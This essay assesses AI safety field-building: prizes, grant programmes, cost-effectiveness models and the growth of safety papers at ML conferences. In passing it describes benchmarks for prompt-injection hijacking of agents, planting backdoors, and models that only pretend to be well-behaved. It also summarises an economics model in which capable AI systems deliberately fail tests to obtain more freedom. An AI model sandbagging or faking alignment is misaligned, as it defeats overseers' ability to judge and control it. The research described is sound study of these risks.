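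The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered another $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for papers that adequately explained how the research related to existential risk from AI, which meant engaging with existing arguments about the risk or how to reduce it. The organisers believed that no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had discussed existential risk so explicitly. Researchers could win a prize for explaining the connection by adding an appendix to a paper they were going to write anyway, which comes close to paying them to relabel their work. But they had to read the arguments and think about them to write the appendix, and some may have chosen their next project differently as a result.

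SafeBench, which opened in March 2024, was the largest of the competitions. Schmidt Sciences paid for $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Nearly 100 submissions arrived and eight won, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter issue from 2025 that also announced the results. The categories were almost the same as the four areas of "Unsolved Problems". Three winners received $50,000 each:

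- Cybench, which tests language models on 40 professional-level hacking tasks.
- AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can take control of AI agents by hiding instructions in the data the agents read.
- BackdoorLLM, which compares ways of planting backdoors in language models.

Five others received $20,000 each. One is a set of more than 13,000 questions that tests what language models know about themselves and their situation. Another, Poser, consists of 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model is well-behaved and the other only pretends to be, and researchers try to tell them apart by examining their internals.

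These are serious pieces of safety research, and some have had practical use. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic have all tested models with Cybench. It is much harder to find a winner whom the competition drew into safety research. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote AgentDojo, and Owain Evans, who co-wrote the questions about self-knowledge, had both given Hendrycks and colleagues feedback on "Unsolved Problems" in 2021. AgentDojo's developers had also presented it at NeurIPS in 2024, before they won, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. They may have had the competition in mind when they built it, but they stood to gain a conference paper either way. The losing entrants might be more informative. If many of those who built their first safety benchmark and won nothing still continued in safety research, that would suggest that the problem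 itself had kept their interest.

The centre came closer to measuring a counterfactual with its computing cluster, which researchers can use free for safety projects. Around 350 researchers had used it by the end of 2024 and had produced 109 papers. In a 2023 survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scale without the cluster. This is good evidence that the cluster enabled research, but the survey covered projects rather than researchers' careers, and groups that applied to use the cluster had already decided to do safety research.

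### Estimating the value of a workshop

In 2023 the centre published cost-effectiveness models for several of these programmes. They are unusual in field-building because they include an explicit estimate of what participants would have done anyway. The models measure a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by an average research scientist, at peak productivity and in the present, on a topic as relevant to safety as robustness to attack. For each participant, the model multiplies several quantities and adds up the result over 60 years:

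research years = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *s* is the weight given to the person's job and *a* is their ability. At time *t*, *h* is how much research they do, *r* is the relevance of their topic, *p* is their productivity, *d* is the discount for work done later, and *q* is the chance that they are still in AI. The modellers calculated this total with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit.

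The values of *r* matter most because they contain the counterfactual. In the model of the Trojan Detection Challenge, research on trojans has a relevance of 10, and the contestants' other research has a relevance of 0.1. The modellers guessed that contestants other than engineers would have spent half their research time on trojans even without the competition, which gives an average relevance of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. They then guessed that the competition would move 2% of the other half, or 1% of these contestants' later research time, to trojans. This raises the average to 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1, or about 5.15. They assumed that engineers returned entirely to their old work.

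For the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, the estimate develops in four steps:

1. The workshop costs $110,000 and reaches more than 500 people. If each of them moved 1% of a 60-year career to safety, the gain would be about 340 research years.
2. A professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. (Students count for more once they graduate.) Because many professors attend, the gain rises to 710.
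3. The modellers replace the 1% with their own guesses about how the workshop would change people's topics, and the gain rises to 5,200.
4. They treat research as worth 20% less for each year of delay, and allow for changes in productivity and for people leaving AI. The gain falls to 360.

The result is about 3,300 research years per $1 million. By the same method, paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year yields 170 per $1 million, so the workshop looks almost twenty times better. The comparison favours the workshop by counting its effects over the rest of people's careers, while counting the scientist's work only until the funding ends. But it also favours the scientist by assuming that they have ten times the average ability and would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety.

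The workshop's advantage depends on a small change in participants' research that lasts for decades. With a discount of 20% a year, a permanent change is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five times its first-year value. If participants went back to their old topics after a year, the workshop would produce about a fifth of the published benefit. The size of the change is just as uncertain.

| Assumed effect of the workshop | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
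|---|---|---|
| As published | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same change, lasting one year | 72 | 650 |
| A quarter of the change, lasting one year | 18 | 160 |

In the last row, the workshop does slightly worse than the scientist. None of these rows is obviously wrong, and the last may be quite realistic, since researchers can return from a conference with many new ideas and then go back to an unfinished paper.

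To make their guesses, the modellers asked people who had run the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They wrote that most of the assumptions followed "a short moment of thought". One reader who went through the code was surprised that a social event costing about $15 a head could produce half a research year per guest. The centre replied that such numbers were uncertain but hardly affected how the programmes compared with one another, since it expected them to change people's research by similar amounts. Another critic answered that nobody knew whether the amounts were similar. If a workshop converts a hundred times as many people as a social, or the reverse, the ranking changes too.

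Survey data would have helped. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, for example, used participants' answers to estimate that the camp had turned between 1.6% and 7.9% of them into safety researchers. The centre's modellers recommended going beyond surveys and comparing participants' research records before and after taking part with those of a control group.

The centre was also judging its own work. It had commissioned the models, its staff supplied many of the numbers, and the relevance of each topic was its own opinion. Even so, its own Scholars programme came out badly, at 6.4 research years for $330,000, or 19 per $1 million, compared with 35 for paying a talented PhD student to work on trojans for five years. Undergraduates are years away from doing research, so the discount removed most of the programme's value. The modellers also thought the programme changed the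 relevance of students' later work relatively little. This fits Woodside's figures, since students who already know about AI safety may well end up working on it anyway.

### Papers without careers

Benchmarks can attract papers without changing anybody's career, since a researcher can publish a higher score and then go back to another subject. Researchers may also raise benchmark scores without making anything safer. The agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues discusses how measures fail once people start to optimise them, and one of its examples is academics who chase publication statistics instead of doing useful research.

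The Center for AI Safety said it ran SafeBench because "Metrics drive the ML field". If researchers are going to compete over scores anyway, it is better for some of those scores to track safety. On this view, a benchmark is worthwhile even if everyone who uses it still thinks of themselves as a vision researcher. Similarly, in the cost-effectiveness models, a hundred researchers who each move 1% of their work to safety count as much as one comparable researcher who moves all of it.

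That is a reasonable way to count research hours but a poor way to count recruits. Someone who spends 1% of their time on safety gives it about half a week a year, which is barely enough to read the new papers. They are unlikely to supervise safety students, review safety papers well or notice that a popular benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful. Karnofsky wanted a community that could handle harder problems later, and one committed researcher is probably worth more to that goal than a hundred occasional ones.

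## Grant competitions open to researchers new to safety

A grant pays for months or years of future work, while a prize rewards work already done, so a grant has a better chance of changing a researcher's direction. Three competitions have offered grants to people outside the field: the Future of Life Institute's programme of 2015, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025. They brought some established researchers from other fields to safety problems, at least for the length of a grant. Together, the Future of Life Institute and the UK institute turned down about a thousand applications. Those applicants' later work could show what difference the grants made, but none of the organisers' accounts of these programmes reports it.

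### Three offers

The Future of Life Institute's programme came before both Karnofsky's argument and "Concrete Problems". In January 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk responded by committing $10 million. *AI grant results* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) reports that about 300 applicants had requested about $100 million by the end of March. The institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals and chose 37. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) put the planned awards at about $7 million, but *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* (Future of Life Institute) gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

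The problems were much less specific than the five in "Concrete Problems". Three teams planned to develop ways for AI systems to learn what people prefer by observing them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and other winners studied autonomous weapons, the economy or public policy. Kumar presented this work as a new branch of research rather than as an appeal to newcomers, but the institute was evidently pleased to have attracted established researchers. The winners Kumar quoted were Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of two major AI associations, and Veloso, a past president of one of them.

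OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on aligning AI systems much more capable than people. At least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, according to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". It also told applicants that alignment was "a solvable machine learning problem", which is close to the recruiting claim. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could ask for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and other research costs.

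One of OpenAI's topics was weak-to-strong generalisation, or what a capable system learns from a less capable supervisor. A researcher can study this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. Suppose the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and a large model would answer 90% correctly if trained on the correct answers. If the large model is trained on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and scores 80%, it has recovered two-thirds of the 30-point gap. A student could write a paper on how to raise that fraction.

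The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, adapted its problems to other disciplines. Its official call, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers who might never have considered AI safety. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the organisers deliberately chose areas they thought the safety community "currently underrates". The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Funding from governments, companies and philanthropists grew from £15 million at the launch to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

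| | Future of Life Institute | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $6.5 million | $10 million | £27 million |
| Typical grant | Often about $60,000 a year for three years | $100,000 to $2 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | About 300 | No total given | More than 800 |
| Finalists | About 75 | No total given | 101 |
| Awards | 37 | No total given | 60 |

OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people applied or won. At the advertised sizes, $10 million could have paid for between five and a hundred grants. One went to Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, according to *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), a University of Virginia press release from that September. OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team by then, which probably made the grantees harder to track. Of the three programmes,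 this one had the stated aim closest to recruitment, but one known recipient is not enough to judge it.

### The 2015 winners

The 2015 programme is the only one old enough to show who stayed in safety research. Nine of the people it funded are fairly easy to identify, and at least four of them already worked on AI risk. Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt were still working on safety five and ten years later, but the programme had not recruited either of them to the field. Benja Fallenstein worked at MIRI, and Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a project that studied when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the institute's $49,310 would help keep a part-time researcher for another year.

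Of the other five, Michael Webb studied AI's effects on the economy and Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, so neither was the kind of machine learning researcher Karnofsky hoped to attract. That leaves three possible recruits, Veloso, Rossi and Dietterich, all senior researchers with long-established interests. The institute has not reported how much of their later work was on safety.

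Dietterich's case shows how hard such a count would be. His project asked how a learning system could notice that it had met a situation its designers had not anticipated, which is very close to what "Concrete Problems" called distributional shift. In 2019 he and Dan Hendrycks published a benchmark that tests whether image classifiers still work on images degraded by blur, fog and other corruptions. One could reasonably count the benchmark as safety research, published four years after the grant, or as an ordinary contribution to computer vision. Even if it counts as safety research, Dietterich might have taken up the subject without the institute's money, because machine learning researchers already cared about unfamiliar data.

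Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after eighteen months. The institute reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but Open Philanthropy also tried to judge which projects would have happened without the grants. It thought nine were promising and unlikely to have gone ahead otherwise, and four more looked particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects probably didn't depend on the competition either.

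These were rough impressions, formed without examining the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy had also funded the programme, and it let the institute's staff read the review before publishing it. But it had no obvious reason to understate the programme's effect, so its view that a good part of the work would have happened anyway is fairly believable.

The competition may also have changed what other funders supported. Partly because of the open letter, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who then got language similar to the institute's into one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that the publicity had also encouraged a DARPA programme on explainable AI, though it had no specific evidence. Such programmes could reach many more researchers than the competition's 37 grants, but they could also give those researchers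 another reason to describe their existing work as safety.

### Oversight for complexity theorists and economists

The Alignment Project tested a more ambitious version of the recruiting claim, that researchers will take up safety if someone states its problems in their own discipline's terms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* groups its research questions by discipline, and the institute suggested that readers go straight to the questions for their own discipline.

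One such problem is how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't check, a harder version of the scalable oversight problem in "Concrete Problems". An AI system might write a million lines of code that no human reviewer could understand. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate whether the code is safe while a person judges. The hope is that a judge who couldn't have found a flaw alone will recognise it once a debater points it out.

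For a complexity theorist, who studies how much computation different problems require, the question is for which problems the rules can guarantee that a judge with limited resources reaches the right answer after hearing two powerful but untrustworthy parties. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras posed roughly this question in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* and proposed new rules. Under these rules, one system (the prover) argues for an answer, and another (the estimator) judges how likely each of the prover's claims is to be true. The guarantee requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover by a certain factor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks researchers to reduce that requirement or prove that it can't be reduced. A theorist could publish either result, and neither requires training a model. Irving is the institute's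 chief scientist, so the institute was partly inviting outsiders to improve its own staff's work.

Economists approach the problem through mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people to act well even when they know more than their regulators or employers and want something different. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the question of what rules would keep an AI system safe when nobody knows everything it can do. It cites earlier papers by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT as possible starting points. The two economists applied with colleagues and won a grant.

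By September 2026, Bergemann, Koh and Morris had a preliminary paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, on AI systems whose goals and abilities are both unknown to the people using them. In their simplest examples, a person wants the system's action *a* to match the state of the world *θ*, so the person's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)². The system has a bias *b*, and its payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)². If the right amount to spend on a task is 5 and the system's bias is 2, the system would spend 7.

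Bergemann and colleagues then considered sandbagging, in which a capable system pretends to be weak. They assumed that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one. If more capable systems are also less biased, the person can give more freedom to systems that pass harder tests. Capable systems then have reason to show what they can do, and weak ones can't pass. In the example, the person does as well as if they had known each system's abilities and bias.

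If more capable systems are more biased, testing doesn't help. The person wants to restrict the capable systems most, but these can fail the tests on purpose and get the freedom meant for weak ones. The best policy is to ignore the test results and allow every system the same actions. Bergemann and colleagues described the model as deliberately oversimplified, but the result still shows when a developer should distrust a test of abilities.

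This is good evidence that a restated problem can reach established researchers. Bergemann and Morris applied tools they had developed over decades to sandbagging, AI oversight and the value of being able to interpret a model, none of which is a standard question in economics. It is less clear that the wording of the problem attracted them. The institute also offered money, and by 2025 an economist could have become interested in AI agents simply by using one. Nobody can know yet whether Bergemann and Morris will write a second or third paper on safety after the grant ends.

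### The rest of the portfolio

The 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three professors. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. He is also working with Ramesh Johari and the statistician John Duchi on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Both projects address safety directly, whatever the researchers worked on before.

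Not all of the winners were newcomers. One grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which was already working to build safer AI. Another went to Surya Ganguli and Eva Silverstein at Stanford. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* had already listed Ganguli among the recipients of $16.6 million in April 2022, along with Ruth Fong, one of Open Philanthropy's first PhD fellows. Counting the newcomers would require checking all 60 teams for earlier safety work.

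The institute announced the awards only in February 2026, so there has been little time for results. Like the economists' paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) credits the Alignment Project; it also credits Coefficient Giving. It concerns using alignment material partway through a model's training, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both published on related methods that spring. So the programme has already supported both research close to what AI companies were doing and outsiders' work in areas the companies were less likely to cover.

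Researchers drawn in by the first round may have to find further funding elsewhere. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it planned to take new applications that summer. By August, it had said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### New words for old work

Researchers have long adjusted their proposals to suit funders. If a funder offers money for safety, a specialist in program synthesis can argue that safe systems must do what people want, and that program synthesis helps computers do that. The specialist can then continue the same research and, when the grant ends, describe it differently to the next funder.

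One of the 2015 projects looks much like this. Its summary begins with the goal of getting computers to perform "tasks that people actually want them to do". The plan was to improve program synthesis with ideas from linguistics about how people infer what a speaker means but doesn't say. Someone who asks for a word starting with "a" probably doesn't want the answer "a", and a helpful system should account for that. This is a small version of the alignment problem, and the researchers may have chosen it for that reason. But a programming languages group could have proposed the same study to almost any funder of computer science.

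After the 2015 programme, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried that some proposals might address safety in name but continue work the researchers "would have carried out anyway". It named no projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, and did not say how many it had in mind, so its account doesn't show how common they were. Still, Open Philanthropy had access to the grantees' reports, and its concern counted against a programme it had supported.

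The small size of the grants probably made matters worse. Open Philanthropy noticed that many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The institute also had to issue its three-year grants as successive one-year awards, which made it harder for professors to plan hires. Myers found that scientists are expensive to redirect, and a professor who can't afford a new student is more likely to connect safety to a current student's thesis than to start a new line of research.

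The Alignment Project's larger grants make it easier for researchers to change research direction, but don't guarantee that they will. Silverstein had already developed the method she and Ganguli are testing, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour should be easier to predict. They will test whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions, which is a safety question. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which would interest any machine learning group. The project could be a change in what they study, a new application of an existing method, or both.

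Funders have tried to guard against relabelling, mostly by asking applicants about it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund of up to £200,000 a project, which asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", and applicants know they have to claim this to win. The fund also pays monthly in arrears and checks progress against agreed milestones, whereas OpenAI asked its grantees only for a brief quarterly email and published results at the end. Close supervision can confirm that a team did the work it promised, but not that the work was new.

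### Following the applicants who lost

Unlike a course or an influential paper, a grant competition produces a list of people who wanted to do the work but didn't get the money. A funder could compare their later publications with the winners'. Neither the organisers' accounts nor Open Philanthropy's review mentions such a comparison.

The rejected finalists would make the fairest comparison, since reviewers had already judged them promising. The UK institute rejected 41 of its 101 finalists. If everyone the Future of Life Institute invited in 2015 sent a full proposal, it rejected about 38. Comparing only proposals close to the cutoff would be better still. Open Philanthropy thought about eight of the 37 winning projects in 2015 had been below the line for funding when it decided to contribute, and six of those eight seemed to be going fairly well a year later. Researchers who narrowly missed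 funding would be a natural match for those eight.

The first stage of the 2015 competition allows an even closer comparison between winners and losers. Dario Amodei, then advising Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy believed they would have failed without him. Four of the ten then won grants and four lost. It is unclear from the records what happened to the other two. Amodei had supported both groups of four, and both had barely passed the first stage. The groups are far too small to prove anything, but someone could read all eight researchers' publications in a few days.

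A larger comparison would also have limits. Suppose half of the researchers in each group would be publishing on safety five years later if the grants made no difference. With *n*₁ winners and *n*₂ losers, chance alone would usually keep the gap between the two groups within

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

With the UK institute's 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 20 percentage points. If 60% of the winners and 50% of the rejected finalists were still in safety, the difference could easily be luck. Adding the finalists from 2015 would narrow the margin to about 15 points, but even then only a large effect would show up clearly. The comparison should also wait until the grants have run out, since winners will naturally publish on safety while a funder is paying them to.

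The later work of rejected applicants would be better evidence of whether publishable problems attract researchers than the difference between winners and losers, because both groups had seen the same problems. If a complexity theorist lost and worked on debate anyway, the problem was probably attractive without the grant. If the theorist dropped the subject while similar winners kept at it, the money mattered more. If a rejected team carried out the same project for another funder, with the sentences about safety removed, the project had almost certainly been relabelled as safety research. Checking this would require the rejected proposals, which the funders presumably still have, and the applicants' permission to use them.

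## Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish every paper they accept, so their records include researchers whom no safety programme reached, while the records of a grant competition cover only applicants. The share of these conferences' papers that are about safety has grown about 25-fold since 2019, and most of the new safety papers have no visible tie to a safety organisation. We would expect this if publishable problems had recruited widely, but nearly all of the growth came after ChatGPT, and many of the papers are on topics that machine learning researchers had other reasons to study.

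### Sorting 55,794 papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (meaning misalignment and the risks of frontier models); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

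| Conference year | Safety papers | Safety's share | Papers accepted on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The analysts finished before NeurIPS 2026 and do not seem to have published an update. Omitting that conference affects the number of safety papers more than safety's share of all papers, because the share has been similar at all three conferences.

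The growth of machine learning explains very little of the rise. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Misclassification can't explain much of the rise either, unless the model made errors far more often on recent papers. Even if all nine of the 2019 safety papers were misclassified, the same error rate would produce only about 40 misclassified papers in 2026.

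A more serious weakness is that the model classified papers only by how authors described their work. Suppose a group has spent years making image classifiers resist malicious changes to their input. It might have written about accuracy in its 2019 abstracts and opened its 2026 abstracts with the safe deployment of frontier models. The model could then count the later papers as safety research even though the group was still doing the same work. Some of the growth is presumably this kind of relabelling, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

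Because of how papers were classified, the figures for 2019 to 2022 may also leave out some of the people the 2016 agenda was most likely to attract. Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems", only scalable oversight appears by name among the 17 topics. The model could easily have put a paper on safe exploration or distributional shift under reliability or general capabilities.

### Papers without a tie to a safety organisation

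The analysts also searched the affiliations and acknowledgments in the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to at least one of these groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the analysts could retrieve had one. The number of papers with a tie grew thirtyfold, but papers without one made up about 85% of the increase in safety papers.

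Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, so the comparison with 2019 exaggerates the change. Over all eight years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a tie. Excluding 2026, the figure is roughly 450 of 1,330, or about a third, compared with 16% in 2026. The fall is still large, and it happened while the dedicated safety organisations were publishing more every year.

Successful recruitment could produce this pattern. Dylan Hadfield-Menell did his PhD at CHAI and now runs a research group at MIT. If one of his students writes a safety paper and thanks no tracked organisation, the paper counts as coming from outside, although a safety centre trained the student's supervisor. So does a paper by a vision researcher who reads "Concrete Problems", likes one of the problems and works on it with ordinary university funding. Karnofsky hoped for a field that could eventually grow without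 his organisation's help, and in such a field most papers would have no tie.

The data would look the same if recruitment had played no part in the growth. A group that has always studied language models may notice that its model gives dangerous advice, look for a way to stop it, and submit the result to ICML, without anyone in the group having heard of a safety fellowship or read a research agenda. A paper can lack a tie whether or not recruitment led to it, so the 804 untied papers of 2026 show where the growth took place but not what caused it.

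The count of ties is also a lower bound. The analysts searched for a fixed list of organisations on the first page and in the first part of the acknowledgments, so they could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. They estimated that they missed around 10% of ties, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 150 to about 167, or 17% of papers. The larger omission is influence that goes unacknowledged, since few people thank a reading group they attended four years earlier or a conference social where somebody described an interesting problem.

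A researcher's tie to an organization doesn't show recruitment either. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, and many of those researchers may have joined for other reasons. The analysts credit Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, with leading 46 papers, but they counted generously, including some papers that its members had only mentored.

Tracking individual researchers could show how many were new to safety and how many stayed. The analysts have released their data and code, and most machine learning researchers have a public list of publications. For each paper with no ties to a safety organisation, one could look up what the first author had published in the three years before and whether they went on to write a second safety paper. The works they cited might give some indication of why they came. The analysts also suggest studying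 citations to see whether papers from safety organisations and papers from outside cite each other.

### The jump after ChatGPT

By the end of 2022, "Concrete Problems" had been out for six years, CHAI had been open for about as long, and Open Philanthropy had chosen its last class of PhD fellows. Safety papers still made up only about 1% of accepted papers. Their share reached 1.5% in 2023 and then nearly tripled in 2024.

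ChatGPT came out in November 2022. ICLR had closed submissions for its 2023 conference that September, so none of the papers submitted there could have been written in response to it. 2024 was the first year in which researchers at all three conferences could have started their papers after using ChatGPT.

Recruitment can take years to affect the number of papers. A student who chose safety in 2018 might become a professor in 2023 and have students publishing a year later. But these delays vary from person to person, so they should spread the growth over many years. The number of safety papers rose from 101 to 370 in one year, which looks more like many people reacting to the same event.

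Growth before ChatGPT gives a rough idea of how much the earlier causes could have achieved alone. Safety's share rose from 0.333% in 2019 to 0.96% in 2022. If it had kept growing at that rate for four more years, it would have reached

0.96% × (0.96 / 0.333)^(4/3) ≈ 3.9%

in 2026, a little under half of the actual share. If one starts from 2020 instead, to avoid relying on nine papers, the projection is only 1.8%, or about a fifth. Both figures cover everything that was driving growth before 2023, including early language models, so publishable problems can claim only part of them. They are probably generous, too, since few subjects keep growing at the pace of their first years.

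Several other things changed at around the same time, and the arrival of capable models was probably the most important. Researchers could now test models that failed in interesting ways. Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and safeguards (meant to prevent misbehavior) together account for 485 papers. Research on dangerous capabilities tests and deceptive models grew from almost nothing. The 2016 agenda had described some of these failures in advance, but now a student could see them by using a chatbot.

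Practical use also led people to safety problems. One person who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the models received data unlike their training data, so the team had to build additional models to check that each scan showed the right body part the right way up. This problem is distributional shift, one of the five that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed in 2016, and the team came to it because its product didn't work.

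Jobs and student interest in safety followed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia was not short of students. Professors who want good students therefore have a reason to offer safety research, whatever they think of the risk.

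More money was also available. Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. But direct grants from philanthropists can't have paid for most of the papers. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy for most of this period, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The next largest philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten, and the Future of Life Institute in eight.

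Public concern had grown too. A PhD student at the University of Amsterdam predicted in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) that this concern would bring academics into the field faster than any other group, because most people who might do research already work at universities. The student had seen signs of this at Amsterdam, where one faculty member wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight and four others had begun reading about existential risk with an open mind. Five academics at one university are not much evidence, but accounts of people changing their interests at the time the growth began are rare. If the student was right about the cause, these were cases of concern-first entry.

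The yearly totals can't separate these causes, which all increased together. The papers' topics are slightly more informative. If alarm about extinction had driven most of the growth, one might expect many papers on AI systems that deceive their overseers. The conference record seems to lean more towards papers on training models to follow instructions and avoid giving harmful answers, which one would expect if the needs of companies and users had driven it. But reviewers may simply have preferred those papers.

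Earlier safety work may have influenced which problems researchers chose, and what they called them, more than how many researchers came. Defenders of the recruiting claim can argue that the thousands who became interested in 2023 found problems already defined, methods ready to copy, and a few professors able to supervise them. This is plausible for alignment training, which accounts for 457 papers and draws heavily on the 2017 work on human feedback by Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues. Without the earlier papers, many newcomers might also have described the same failures as bugs. But the problems, methods and supervisors had been available for years while few researchers entered the field, so it is harder to credit the earlier work with the number who came.

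### Wider definitions of safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research on new technologies, counted far more safety research because it used a much wider definition. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO trained a model to find articles on safety, security and related concerns in a very large collection of academic work, and found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. By the narrower definition, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023.

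| | Conference classification | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Accepted papers at three conferences | Articles with English titles and abstracts |
| Definition of safety | Misalignment and risks of frontier models | Safety, security and related concerns |
| Safety papers | 215 (2019 to 2023) | About 45,000 (2018 to 2023) |
| Share of AI research | 0.9% | About 2% |
| Growth | Elevenfold, 2019 to 2023 | About fourfold, 2018 to 2023 |

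ETO warned that its model sometimes counted articles that didn't belong and that all its figures were estimates. Still, in both counts, safety is a small but fast-growing part of the field. ETO's count made an especially large jump in 2023, a year before the conference count did. A quick response by researchers to ChatGPT could explain the gap, since it takes months to get a paper accepted.

Under the wide definition, a total of 45,000 articles and a fourfold rise in annual output imply that there were already between 3,000 and 5,000 articles in 2018. One research agenda and a few new programmes are unlikely to have produced most of those within two years. Much of the work that ETO counts must come from established subjects such as security and reliability, whose researchers did not need to be recruited.

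ETO also found that safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A young researcher in 2016 might have expected a safety paper to hurt their career, but by 2023 it seems to have been a good way to get noticed. The average may be misleading, because a few famous papers can raise it a lot, and citations don't show that a researcher meant to stay in the field. Still, the difference suggests that the professional obstacle Karnofsky described had become much smaller.

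Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that academics were already contributing a great deal without any recruitment. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then asked what fraction of their work helped with the long-term problem:

relevant fraction = (*C* × *O* × *L*) + (*S* × *L*)

*C* is the share of AI work that goes into making systems more capable, *O* is the part of that work that also helps with short-term safety, and *S* is the share of AI work that goes directly into short-term safety. *L* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then assumed that a unit of this work was worth 80% less than a unit of research aimed at the long-term problem.

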